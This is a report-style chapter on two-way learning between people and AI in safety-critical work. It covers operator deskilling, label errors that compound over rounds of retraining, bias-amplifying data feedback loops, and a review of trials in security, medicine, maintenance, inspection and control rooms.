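In most automated systems, an operator's loss of skill matters when she has to take over, but in a learning loop it matters sooner because engineers train the next version of the model on her judgements.

Suppose technicians judge all 300 flags by ear and with a hand-held instrument, without opening the bearings. At first they correctly identify 90% of the failing bearings and 90% of the sound ones. After some years, both figures fall to 80%.

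| | Skill at 90% | Skill at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults labelled "fault" | 63 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| False flags labelled "fault" | 23 of 230 | 46 of 230 |
| Wrong labels in total | 30 | 60 |
| Share of "fault" labels that are right | 73% | 55% |

A loss of ten points doubles the number of wrong labels, even if the technicians never defer to the model and judge every pump as honestly as they can. This problem differs from over-reliance, so a display that persuaded technicians to trust the model less would not solve it.

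Lost skill can also make the model look better than it is. The plant estimates how many faults the model misses by examining a random tenth of the unflagged pumps. If the model misses 30 faults a year, the sample will contain three on average. Technicians who recognise 90% of them will find 2.7 on average, which gives an estimate of 27 misses and a recall of 72%. If they recognise only 60%, they will find 1.8, and the estimate becomes 18 misses and a recall of 80%. Managers might then decide that the plant needs fewer checks by people, even though the model has not improved.

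The engineers could avoid much of this by basing the labels on bearings that a workshop has opened, but someone there would still have to recognise early pitting.

### When a skill can be let go

People have given up many skills to machines without regret. The letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) responds to the Polish study by arguing that doctors may be experiencing "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps might put more effort into exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The letter compares this shift with what happened after calculators and autopilots arrived.

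They consider reallocation unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". That is a reasonable test, but the Polish study does not show that it was met. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

A plant could accept a good deal of deskilling if the only danger were the model being switched off. In the earlier example, the technician found 75% of faults alone and 78.5% with the model. Suppose years of use cut her unaided detection to 60%, and the model is off for one week in 50. Over the year she would still find 78.1% of faults, more than she did before the plant had a model. But this calculation assumes outages happen at random. A power failure that disables the sensors could also damage the pumps, leaving her to work alone when faults are more likely.

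A misleading model is the greater danger because it can affect her work every week. The 78.5% total was based on her finding 40% of the faults that the model missed. If her skill declined and she found only 25% of them, her total would be 74% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 25), slightly worse than she did with no model.

Some skills are safer to lose than others. The technician can safely forget how to calculate a bearing's shock rate by hand if her instrument does it independently of the model. The plant could let fewer people practise diagnosing cooling-water pumps by ear, because a missed fault there does little harm and an outside specialist can come the next day. But the person on shift has to be able to shut down a leaking solvent pump correctly within minutes. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without the AI, which would show whether operators still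 have such skills.

A learning loop makes the test harder to pass. Engineers ask technicians for labels partly to discover where the model is wrong, so they need the technicians' diagnostic skill even while the model works normally. The plant could let that skill decline only if it had another source of ground truth, such as routine inspection of removed bearings by people who still know what early damage looks like.

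## Errors over repeated rounds of retraining

Over-reliance and lost skill lead operators to add wrong labels to the training data. A single round of retraining on such labels can still improve a model, as long as people correct more errors than they introduce. Over many rounds that balance can shift, because each new version changes how many errors need correcting and how hard people look for them.

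### A simple model of the loop

The pump plant is a poor example for this calculation, because nobody reviews its unflagged pumps. Suppose instead that a model judges every circuit board on an inspection line from a photograph, and that an inspector reviews every verdict. Engineers then train the next version on the inspectors' answers. The model is wrong on a share e of the boards. Inspectors correct a share c of its errors and spoil a share i of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones. If the next version learns the inspectors' answers exactly, its error rate is

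e(next) = (1 − c)e + i(1 − e)

The first term is the errors that inspectors left uncorrected, and the second is the right answers that they changed to wrong ones. The error rate stops changing when inspectors introduce as many errors as they correct, which happens at e = i / (c + i).

Suppose the first version is wrong on 10% of boards and inspectors change 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table compares a group that corrects half the errors with a group that corrects a tenth of them.

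| Rounds of retraining | Error, c = 50% | Agreement, c = 50% | Error, c = 10% | Agreement, c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 94.7% | 10.8% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 95.5% | 11.5% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 96.1% | 13.1% | 96.9% |
| Final level | 3.8% | 96.2% | 16.7% | 96.7% |

The first group cuts the error rate by more than half, and the second lets it rise by two thirds. Yet both groups end up agreeing with the model on nearly the same share of boards, with slightly higher agreement in the second. If inspectors defer completely (c and i are both zero), the error rate stays at 10% and agreement is 100%. A plant that tests 200 randomly chosen boards electrically could easily tell the first two loops apart, since it would find about 8 model errors in the first and 33 in the second.

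The formula also shows that more accurate models are harder to improve. At an error rate of 10%, inspectors see nine right answers for every wrong one, so if they wrongly change 2% of the right answers, they must correct 18% of the errors to keep the error rate from rising. At an error rate of 5%, they must correct 38%, so the same inspectors can improve an early version of a model and make a later one worse.

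The Siemens workers described earlier, who inspected product images with an AI's help, provide realistic rates for correcting and introducing errors. Those who saw only the AI's score corrected 86.4% of its errors and changed 6.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If these rates held in every round of retraining, the error rate would settle at 7.0%. Workers who also saw heatmaps corrected 96.9% of the errors and changed 1.4% of the right answers, so the error rate would settle at 1.4%. Nobody retrained that model, so these long-run error rates are projections from a single session.

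The calculation assumes that the boards don't change and that engineers train only on the latest answers. Keeping older data would slow any rise or fall in errors. It also assumes that the model copies every answer, but a real model tends to learn the majority answer for boards that look alike. Random slips on 2% of the boards would then mostly disappear. The inspectors' corrections would mostly disappear too if they caught a recurring error only one time in ten, because the model would learn the wrong answer from the other nine labels.

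### When people correct fewer errors over time

The least realistic assumption is that the correction rate c stays constant. Inspectors may check less carefully as they come to trust the model, or lose some of their skill. The rate can also fall even if the inspectors don't change, because they remove the easy errors first.

Suppose inspectors catch 90% of the model's errors on the easy half of the boards but only 10% on the difficult half. In the first round they catch 50% overall, and the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%, as in the table. Most of the remaining errors are on the difficult boards, so the same inspectors catch only 26% in the second round. The error rate then gradually rises again and settles at 9.4% (2.2% on the easy boards and 16.7% on the difficult ones), so a good first round is weak evidence that later rounds will go well.

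Growing deference has a similar effect. In the next table, the correction rate falls by ten percentage points each round until it reaches 10%, and inspectors still change 2% of right answers to wrong ones.

| Rounds of retraining | Errors that inspectors correct | Model's error rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.8% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 30% | 5.9% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 6.0% | 96.9% |
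| 4 | 10% | 6.7% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 10.7% | 97.1% |

Between the second and fourth rounds the model gets worse while agreement rises, so a manager who watched only agreement would see four rounds of steady progress. By the eighth round the model makes more errors than the version the plant started with, but agreement has fallen less than half a point from its peak.

Independently verified labels can counteract this. Suppose the plant tests a random share v of the boards electrically and uses those results in place of the inspectors' answers. The error rate after retraining is then

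e(next) = (1 − v)[(1 − c)e + i(1 − e)]

With a tenth of the boards tested, the error rate of the loop with weak inspectors settles at 8.7% instead of 16.7%, which is better than the first version. The loop with careful inspectors improves much less, settling at 3.2% instead of 3.8%. This again assumes that the model copies every label. In practice, engineers would have to give the tested boards extra weight, or relabel similar boards, to keep the untested majority from outweighing them.

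### Stable points in general

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, developed a more general theory that does not assume fixed rates of correction. It centres on what they call the collaborative characteristic function. For a model of quality U, measured against the ground truth, the function gives the average quality of people's answers when they work with that model:

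Δ(U) = U + δ

Here δ is what people add, and it is negative if they make the answers worse. Engineers usually can't observe U, so they train the next version to match people's latest answers. If that version learns those answers perfectly, its quality equals the assisted quality of the previous round.

The process is easiest to follow on a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the assisted quality on the vertical axis, so that the two are equal on the diagonal. Where the function's curve lies above the diagonal, people improve on the model and the next version is better, while the next version is worse where the curve lies below. The loop stops at a stable point, where the curve meets the diagonal.

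Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never make the answers worse, whatever the model's quality, then quality never falls from one version to the next and eventually stabilizes. Quality also stabilizes if people never make the answers better, but in that case it never rises. A stable loop may therefore have settled at a good or a bad level of quality.

For the circuit boards, the function is the straight line Δ(U) = c + (1 − c − i)U. It crosses the diagonal Δ(U) = U only once, so the loop ends at the same error rate whatever the quality of the first version. A curved function can have several stable points, and the quality of the first version then affects which one the loop reaches.

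Suppose inspectors correct half of the model's errors when it is wrong on fewer than 12% of boards, but fall behind above that level and correct only 5% of them. A plant whose model starts with an error rate of 10% will settle at 3.8%, while one that starts at 15% will get worse with every round until it settles at 28.6%, even with the same inspectors and retraining schedule. The second plant would do better to improve its first model on verified data before retraining on the inspectors' answers.

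Perfect learning is a strong assumption, and Sühr and colleagues also consider imperfect learning. Suppose a model is 90% accurate and inspectors raise that to 93%, but the next version learns their answers so imperfectly that it reaches only 89%. The new model is then worse than the old one, even though people improved on the old one. A model trained on answers with random mistakes may also be more accurate than those answers. The result depends on how much of people's improvement the next version retains.

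A company can't tell whether a loop is improving or deteriorating without some measurement of the truth. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm people's answers, or at least training only on answers that are probably right. In medicine, doctors could also follow up with patients to see whether the first diagnosis was correct. On the graph, verified test cases show where the loop is on the diagonal, and verified training labels move the next version further to the right than people's answers would.

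### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues tested part of this theory on knapsack problems, for which they could calculate the right answer. In a knapsack problem, a person chooses from items with different weights and values, trying to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten 18-item problems. The score was the value packed as a percentage of the best possible value. The researchers analysed results from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study.

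Some participants worked alone, and others saw a solution from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%. People with the worst model scored 89.4%, far above the model itself. People with the best model scored 92.6%, only half a point above the model, and that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore estimate that a loop starting anywhere in this range would settle at about 92%. People who worked alone scored 90.9%, so the projected gain from the loop is small.

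Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model's, although the screen showed the value of both. As the models improved, people followed them more often, but when they submitted their own solution instead, it was more likely to be worse than the model's. Always submitting the better of the two would have raised the stable point. An inspector or technician has no display showing which answer is better, and would presumably find it harder to know when to keep the model's.

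Bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% did not improve participants' average scores, which stayed between 88.6% and 90% at every bonus level. The researchers varied the payment only for people working without a model, so they are assuming that it would make no difference to assisted work.

The equilibrium of 92% is also a projection, because nobody retrained a model on participants' solutions. The researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions, which took fewer resources than running one round after another, and chose models that covered a wide range of quality. A model trained on people's own solutions could have made different mistakes, perhaps ones that people are worse at noticing. The experiment is useful evidence about the shape of the function in a single round, but it doesn't show whether a real loop would follow the predicted path.

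### How repeated copying enlarges a bias

A model may not copy its training data faithfully, even if nobody corrupts the answers in it. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when some of a model's outputs become training labels for its successor.

Suppose a plant has 900 recordings that look alike to the model, 300 from failing bearings and 600 from cavitation. A model that always gives the more likely answer will label them all as cavitation. The plant then adds another 900 recordings with the same mix. Technicians diagnose half of them independently and find 150 failing bearings, and the model labels the other half as cavitation. Of the 1,800 recordings, 450 are now labelled as failing bearings, so their share has fallen from 33% to 25%. If the plant keeps adding recordings this way, the share will approach 17%.

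A model that gave answers at random in the same proportions as the data, one third "fault" and two thirds "cavitation", would keep the share of "fault" at 33%. Taori and Hashimoto found that models that behave more like this are more stable under repeated retraining. Random answers are a poor basis for deciding which pump to open, so a plant could instead show the technician the 33% probability and leave the model's own answer out of the training data.

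Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on how far a bias can grow. In each round, the dataset gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If a newly trained model never exceeds the bias of its training data by more than δ, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, then the total increase in bias stays within

((m + k) / m) × δ

however many rounds follow. With δ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if people label half of the new examples and 10 points if they label a fifth. If people label none, there is no limit.

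In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. They began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds.

| New labels from the model | Change in accuracy | Change in the share of pictures called dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.4 points | +0.3 points |
| 80% | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |

Accuracy rose because the dataset grew tenfold, but the classifier's bias towards the most common answer also increased slightly. A plant that checked only overall accuracy would have approved every update. In fault detection, the most common answer is usually "no fault", so even a small increase in this bias could cause the classifier to miss a rare and dangerous defect.

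A second experiment produced a much stronger bias. It used pictures of activities such as cooking, and the researchers looked at activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model already predicted "female" for about 90% of these pictures, before any of its outputs had entered the training data. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion therefore came from the first round of training, and feedback made it worse. A larger share of human labels helped little, because δ was about 20 points and the theoretical limit was too high to offer any protection.

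The limit depends on labels that people assigned without the model's influence (m). A technician's label may not qualify if she saw the model's flag before confirming it, and if she confirms nearly every flag, her labels belong with the model's own (k). Labels assigned after opening the bearing belong in m. They also correct mistakes that technicians would have made on their own, which ordinary human labels in Taori and Hashimoto's set-up would not.

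### Medical models trained on AI-generated records

In the circuit-board calculation, complete deference left the error rate at 10% because every version copied the last one exactly. Imperfect copying can produce much worse results, as He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained medical models over four generations on text and images produced by their predecessors. Each generation started from the same original model, so that any decline would come from the data. Nobody corrected the outputs before the next generation trained on them. The study therefore leaves out the human half of reciprocal learning, and its results suggest how a loop could deteriorate if people approved everything.

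One of the models wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation saw the real images, but learned from the previous generation's reports. At first, 96.2% of the reports were unique, but by the fourth generation only 0.9% were. The vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. Reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The average length of the reports hardly changed, so they would have looked unchanged at a glance.

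In a related experiment on written radiology reports, rare findings disappeared first. By the fourth generation, a sample of the reports contained no mention of masses, nodules or fractures, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. The preprint has some inconsistencies, such as giving both a fall from 82% to 30% and a rise from 34% to 95% for how often the X-ray model reported a collapsed lung. The loss of variety is much better established than the exact figures for any one disease.

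He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. The physicians had to change 57% of the text from the first generation and 88% from the last two. This shows that people could still recognise the decline, but the physicians' edits did not go back into training. A reciprocal loop would have used them, and the quality of the text might then have declined more slowly or not at all.

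Adding authentic records to the training data slowed the decline, and a larger share of them helped more. Producing more AI-written reports did not prevent it. Filtering out poor synthetic reports helped when a quarter of the data was real, but the vocabulary was still only 93 words, compared with 43 for an unfiltered mix. A small quota of fresh data may be too little if AI wrote the rest. "Real" data in this study means text that people wrote, not verified diagnoses, so it can also contain mistakes.

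### Wrong predictions that become the record

In clinical work, a wrong prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts, as in the earlier artificial-lung example. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In their scenario, doctors who trust a false prediction of death switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies.

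About 10% of the patients died. In several of the simulations, the first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of those who would have survived, or 180 of every 1,000 patients. In the worst case, doctors would always follow the model and its false predictions would always prove fatal. The record would then show 280 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 100, and 64% of the "death" labels would come from the model's errors. At the pump plant, a technician who accepts a false flag and records a fault without opening the bearing has the same effect on the training data, although the bearing is unharmed.

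When doctors trusted the model completely, its false-positive rate kept growing as the researchers updated it. The rate grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only part of the time. In one comparison, a model the researchers never updated did better than one updated on the corrupted labels, but worse than one updated on clean labels.

The usual test score, the AUC, could fail to show a rise in false positives because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. In one simulation, the AUC stayed level while the false-positive rate climbed. If every patient's predicted risk rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more of the healthy patients cross the warning threshold.

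In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined which of engineers' choices speed up or slow the deterioration. They again assumed that every false positive would become a label.

- **Threshold:** The setting with the best initial balance of precision and recall had a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter setting, at 9%, gave a better model after a few years of updates.
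- **Size of the model:** With a false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods to limit overfitting helped.
- **Old data:** If engineers kept the original training data, the frequency of updates made little difference. If they trained only on a moving window of recent cases, frequent updates did more damage.

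The last result conflicts with the usual response to drift, which is to rely more on recent data. A library of old verified cases, like the one described earlier for rare faults, would reduce the conflict.

Software was poor at finding the corrupted labels. It found randomly wrong labels fairly well in one dataset but had more trouble with labels the model had corrupted, and in another dataset no method did better than chance. This makes sense, because the wrong labels all agree with what the model already predicted. The most effective remedy in these simulations was to discard every new case that the model had predicted as positive. At the pump plant, that would mean discarding all 300 flags, including the 70 real faults. The plant has almost no other source of new faults, so it would have to verify the flagged cases instead.

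Adam and colleagues also suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and after she sees the prediction, for randomly selected patients, so that engineers can leave out cases where the model's predictions seem unreliable. Her first opinion may still be wrong, so an inspection or a later test result is better evidence where one exists.

All of these results come from simulations, but an estimate for a hospital system in use is more reassuring. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They examined the opposite problem, described earlier, in which successful treatment makes a correct warning look false. They followed up 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often this happened, then simulated retraining.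 The estimated effect on the AUC was under 2% at any one retraining, but it added up over time. Leaving out patients who had an alert and then did well may reduce the effect.

*No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (HealthDay, 2023) describes a simulation by Vaid and colleagues with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% in specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies. The size of the loss depends on how often people act on the warnings and how often their action works, so a plant can't assume that either hospital's figure applies to it.

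### Conditions for convergence

Separate theoretical work deals with when a loop between a model and its training data settles down. The paper *Reciprocal Learning* uses the term in a narrower sense than usual, for any algorithm that learns from data and then changes the data according to what it has learned. Self-training, in which a model labels new cases for itself, and active learning are both examples, and neither requires the people involved to learn anything.

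The paper proves that such a loop converges to an approximately optimal model under certain conditions. The loss function must satisfy some mathematical assumptions, and the model must give probabilities rather than answers alone. The rule that changes the training data must be "non-greedy", a technical condition on how it alters the dataset, and must either involve some randomness or include a penalty that restrains it (regularisation).

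The proof works by showing that the loop is a contraction, meaning each round brings any two starting points closer by at least a fixed factor. In the circuit-board loop, a simple case, c = 50% and i = 2% mean that each round multiplies the distance from the final error rate by 1 − c − i, or 0.48. Two plants that start with error rates of 10% and 30% are 20 points apart at first, 9.6 after one round and 4.6 after two, and both approach 3.8%. With c = 10% the factor is 0.88, so the loop still converges, but more slowly and to an error rate of 16.7%.

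Convergence therefore does not guarantee accuracy when the labels are wrong. The theorem's conditions cover the algorithm and how it changes its data, but not outside changes to the process, such as a technician becoming more deferential each year. Random audits would fit the condition on randomness, because chance would decide some of the cases that enter the dataset. But they would lower the final error rate only if someone opened the audited bearings, because asking the same technicians for another opinion would not change c or i.

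## Trials of systems built for two-way learning

Neither the knapsack experiment nor the study of AI-written medical records used people's answers to retrain the model. In a full trial of reciprocal learning, engineers would update a model several times on people's judgements, and researchers would test the same people without the model before the first update and after the last. The most developed attempt so far concerns text messages rather than machinery.

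### Classifying messages over eight cycles

Fusion, the message-classification system described earlier, looks for signs of drug trafficking and hacker attacks in online forums. Zagalsky and colleagues chose this kind of task because messages arrive too fast for experts to read them all, while a model alone often lacks the context to interpret them. In both case studies, experts on the forum's subject worked with the model, and the team developed the software in stages during the studies.

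In an invented example of one cycle, a forum user offers "fresh snow, shipped flat", and the model classifies the message as winter sports. The expert corrects the label and marks "snow" as a word for cocaine. The software then shows her that the updated model also gives weight to "flat", which is common in the messages she has labelled as drug sales. She realises that sellers use the word for packages thin enough to pass as letters. She can now recognise a sale that never mentions a drug, even without the model.

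Keywords make this exchange fairly easy because the expert can read them and the model can use them. A vibration model, by contrast, may have thousands of parameters that mean nothing to a technician. A plant would first have to translate those parameters into something the technician can check, such as how often shocks occur.

The evidence of learning is stronger for the model than for the experts. Zagalsky and colleagues found that experts clearly improved the model's classifications over time. They also reported that expert and model together developed their "conceptualization" of the subject, or knowledge of how to classify the messages, but acknowledged that this shared knowledge is hard to capture and represent. The two later experiments in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* addressed part of this problem by following how both the people and the model learned over eight cycles, instead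 of relying on the model's scores alone.

An expert's concepts can change without her work improving. A longer list of keywords may not help her classify messages when Fusion is off, and some of the new keywords may come from the model's errors.

Ground truth is also harder to establish for a message than for a bearing, which a fitter can open and inspect. Often, one expert's reading can be checked only against another expert's. If an expert labels every message containing "snow" as a drug sale, including those about skiing, a model that learns from her could repeat the mistake and still get a perfect score when tested on her labels.

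The same research group has since applied the method to other security problems. In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues report that experts and text-classification models working together came to understand professional hackers better and detected threats more accurately. *Detecting terrorist influencers using reciprocal human-machine learning* searches 6,000 jihadist forum posts from 2017 and 2018 for preachers who call for violence. Archived posts are convenient for research because they don't change during the study. On a live forum, sellers or preachers might change their vocabulary once they noticed they were being detected, and both the expert and the model would have to adapt.

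### Evidence that people learned

In *How and What Can Humans Learn from Being in the Loop?*, Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what people do when a model disagrees with them. They asked one lung specialist to diagnose 20 chest X-rays, choosing from eight diseases each time. He then saw the model's diagnosis of each image and could change his own. In a second experiment, he did the same with 20 new X-rays but also saw the probabilities the model gave to the possible diseases.

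The researchers sorted the answers into what they call a contradiction matrix. Where only the model is right, the person has something to learn, and where only the person is right, engineers should correct the model. Converted from percentages into numbers of images, the results were:

| | First set, before seeing the model's answer | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
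| Both right | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Only the physician right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither right | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The physician's accuracy rose from 15% to 25% in the first experiment and from 20% to 40% in the second. He changed 7 diagnoses in the first, for a net gain of two right answers, and 12 in the second, for a net gain of four. Many of the other changes must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If he had copied the model, he would have scored 60% both times.

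Abdel-Karim and colleagues conclude that showing the model's uncertainty made the experiment's only participant much more willing to reconsider. He said the probabilities helped him judge the system's answers. But the second set contained different images and he had already practised on the first, so this one-person experiment can't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

These gains are also gains in assisted performance. The design incidentally includes a weak test of unaided learning, because the physician worked through the first set with the model's answers, then judged the second set before seeing the model's answers to it. He got 4 of 20 right, up from 3 on the first set. One more correct image is no evidence of learning, and he had seen only the model's answers in between, not confirmed diagnoses.

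The task was unlike the specialist's normal work, because in a clinic he would rarely diagnose from a single low-resolution image. He got 3 of 20 right, while guessing among the eight diseases would average 2.5, so he was probably missing information that he would have in a clinic. The researchers also chose images on which the model did well, so that he would not dismiss it at once. He wanted to point out features that the model had probably overlooked in 4 images of the first set and 5 of the second. The researchers could have used those comments as training data, but they report no retraining.

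The closest industrial experiments come from the Vienna group. Nixdorf and colleagues refer to laboratory tests that Nixdorf completed in 2024 to validate the four principles of reciprocal learning. He built a chat program that helps technicians repair a pneumatic cylinder, a piston driven by compressed air. Users could ask it for help, correct its answers and add new knowledge, which the program used in later conversations. Practitioners first discussed the design in a focus group. In a simulated repair task, novices showed a significant learning effect, and experienced users were significantly more willing to keep using the program than a similar assistant that could not learn.

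That second result is encouraging because two-way learning depends on experts continuing to teach the program. In the image-marking study by Honeycutt and colleagues, by contrast, people who corrected a program trusted it less. Both results can hold, since an expert can distrust a program's present answers and still want to improve it. However, experts' willingness to teach is not evidence that their teaching made the program more accurate.

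The novices and experts also had different roles, with the novices learning from the program and the experts there to teach it. This arrangement could greatly benefit a factory by passing knowledge from experienced workers to new ones. But full reciprocal learning requires the same people to both teach and learn, and an expert who only fills the knowledge base may learn nothing about cylinders from the program.

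*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people and a robot practised urban search and rescue. Structured exercises in learning together improved people's understanding and their picture of how their partner worked, but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

### Evidence that the model learned

In factory inspection, showing that the model learned is easier than showing that the inspectors did. *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (2025) presents a framework for companies that want to start using machine learning but have no labelled images. People label images, engineers train a model on them, and as the model improves, people have less to do on each new batch. In an example with steel surfaces, the model's performance rose while the manual work gradually fell.

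The framework has three safeguards. Uncertainty detection flags predictions that may be unreliable, explanations let people check what an answer is based on, and comparing different models can expose errors that only some of them make. In the steel example, these safeguards automatically identified every wrong prediction.

A system that catches every error on one dataset may still miss errors elsewhere. If the test had included 100 wrong predictions, for instance, a system that normally misses 3% of its errors would still have caught them all about 5% of the time. Using several models, like asking several technicians, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If all the models learned from images without hairline cracks, they could all miss every such crack.

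The reduction in manual work benefits the factory, but its effect on the inspectors is unclear. If the software sends them only doubtful images, they may get better at difficult cases through practice. But they would rarely see ordinary defects, or defects that the models classified as sound with high confidence. The framework is designed for safe and efficient inspection, not for teaching inspectors, so the intended learning is one-way.

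### Proposals for control rooms

Two-way learning is still mainly a plan for power grids, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective on what systems for two-way learning would need, rather than a trial. The researchers worked out scenarios at a joint workshop with companies that run these networks, including the French grid operator RTE, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal, which manages Portuguese air traffic. They want people and AI to keep learning from each other, which they call co-learning, but write that real-world examples "remain limited".

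In the power-grid scenario, an assistant recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines and learns continuously from the controllers' responses. Controllers can reroute power through different connections, change how much each power station generates, limit consumption or use batteries. At present they look for a solution by hand and test it in a simulation.

Every such decision has what Mussi and colleagues call a last time to decide:

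last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overload alarm sounds at 14:00, the line will disconnect automatically at 14:20, and rerouting the power takes five minutes. The controller has to decide by 14:15. If the assistant needs one minute to produce its recommendations and she needs four minutes to simulate each one, she can check three. That leaves her too little time to explain why she rejected two of them, or to study why the assistant ranked the other one first. Much of the learning would have to happen in a review afterwards.

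Such a review could be more informative on a grid than at the pump plant. When a technician replaces a bearing, nobody sees how long it would have lasted. A grid controller can rerun the afternoon in the simulation with the action she rejected and compare the results. The comparison depends on the simulation's accuracy, but it would give both her and the assistant feedback on the rejected action.

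The railway companies are considering two arrangements. In the more automated one, the AI detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and carries out the new plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, dispatchers and the AI both propose plans and check each other's. The second gives dispatchers far more practice in rescheduling, so it is the better candidate for reciprocal learning. In both arrangements, it is hard to judge a decision by its results. Holding one train can delay others across the network an hour later, when several further decisions and perhaps a signal failure have also had an effect. A label such as "dispatcher accepted the plan" does not show whether the decision was good.

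In air traffic control, supervisors divide the airspace into sectors that controllers can manage safely. They split a sector when traffic builds up and merge sectors when it falls, using information scattered over several systems. The proposed AI would predict when a change is needed and either recommend it or make it automatically. Mussi and colleagues point out that the goals conflict, since admitting more aircraft to a sector raises capacity but can increase the controller's workload and the risk. A supervisor who rejects a plan may disagree with the AI's forecast, or may accept the forecast but want a larger safety margin. Engineers would have to record the reason, because only a disagreement with the forecast is evidence about traffic.

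Mussi and colleagues describe human learning in these settings as learning to understand both the task and the AI's behaviour accurately. A controller needs both, but only understanding the task counts as reciprocal learning under the stricter definition. Mussi and colleagues also argue that AI must preserve human skills, and that current systems can take in human feedback without being designed to improve human performance. The call for continuous learning will be difficult to reconcile with safety approval, since Adelard doubts that engineers could justify such learning in most safety-related uses.

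A simulation can explore how such a loop might behave, but the designer has to supply the learning. Maathuis and Cools modelled a military planner and an AI assistant with a set of equations. The one for the planner is:

rate of change of expertise = α₁F − β₁C

F is the feedback that the planner receives from the AI, C is mental workload, and α₁ and β₁ set the strength of each effect. Expertise therefore grows whenever the feedback outweighs the workload, even if the feedback is wrong. In a simulated one-hour planning session, the expertise of both partners rose during the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed, and the planned strike met the model's test of proportionality for only 44% of the time. Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective in this setting, but no people took part, so the rise in expertise follows from the equations and is not a finding about planners. One equation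 also seems to have a sign error. As printed, it makes the planner's workload grow faster when the AI takes over more of the work, although the accompanying text describes that term as relief.

### The systems compared

| System | Sector and people | Duration and updates | Evidence about people | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Online security, subject experts | Eight learning cycles | Concepts developed, learning tracked in two experiments | Experts improved its classifications |
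| X-ray diagnosis | Medicine, one lung specialist | Two sets of 20 images, no retraining reported | More accurate after seeing the model's answers, one more image right unaided | Comments collected |
| Repair assistant | Maintenance, novices and experts | Simulated repair, users can add knowledge | Novices learned | Experts more willing to keep using it |
| Steel inspection | Manufacturing, people who label images | Repeated rounds of labelling | Not an aim of the framework | Improved as manual work fell |
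| Control-room assistants | Grids, railways and air traffic | Proposal | Intended | Intended |
| Military planning | Simulation without participants | One simulated hour | Assumed in the equations | Assumed in the equations |

The X-ray experiment took its reference diagnoses from a public database, not from the physician or the model. None of the industrial entries in the table combines repeated retraining with a before-and-after test of the same operators working unaided. NASA's work on unusual landings used real flights and real experts, but it also measured only the classifier.

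### Why long trials are rare

There is little research on any kind of work with AI in safety-critical industries. *Unpacking Human-AI interaction (HAII) in safety-critical industries* (Bach, 2023) summarises a review that Bach led at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The reviewers looked for peer-reviewed studies that measured the interaction between real end users and a specific AI system or prototype in such an industry. Their search found 481 articles, of which 13 (2.7%) met all the criteria.

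Some of the other 468 articles may have been excluded because they were on other subjects, not because they were poor studies. A study could qualify without retraining the model or testing anyone unaided, so possibly none of the 13 was a trial of reciprocal learning. The studies most often measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. Objective measures such as task completion time, eye movements and heart rate variability were the next most common. None of these measures shows that an operator has become better at finding faults.

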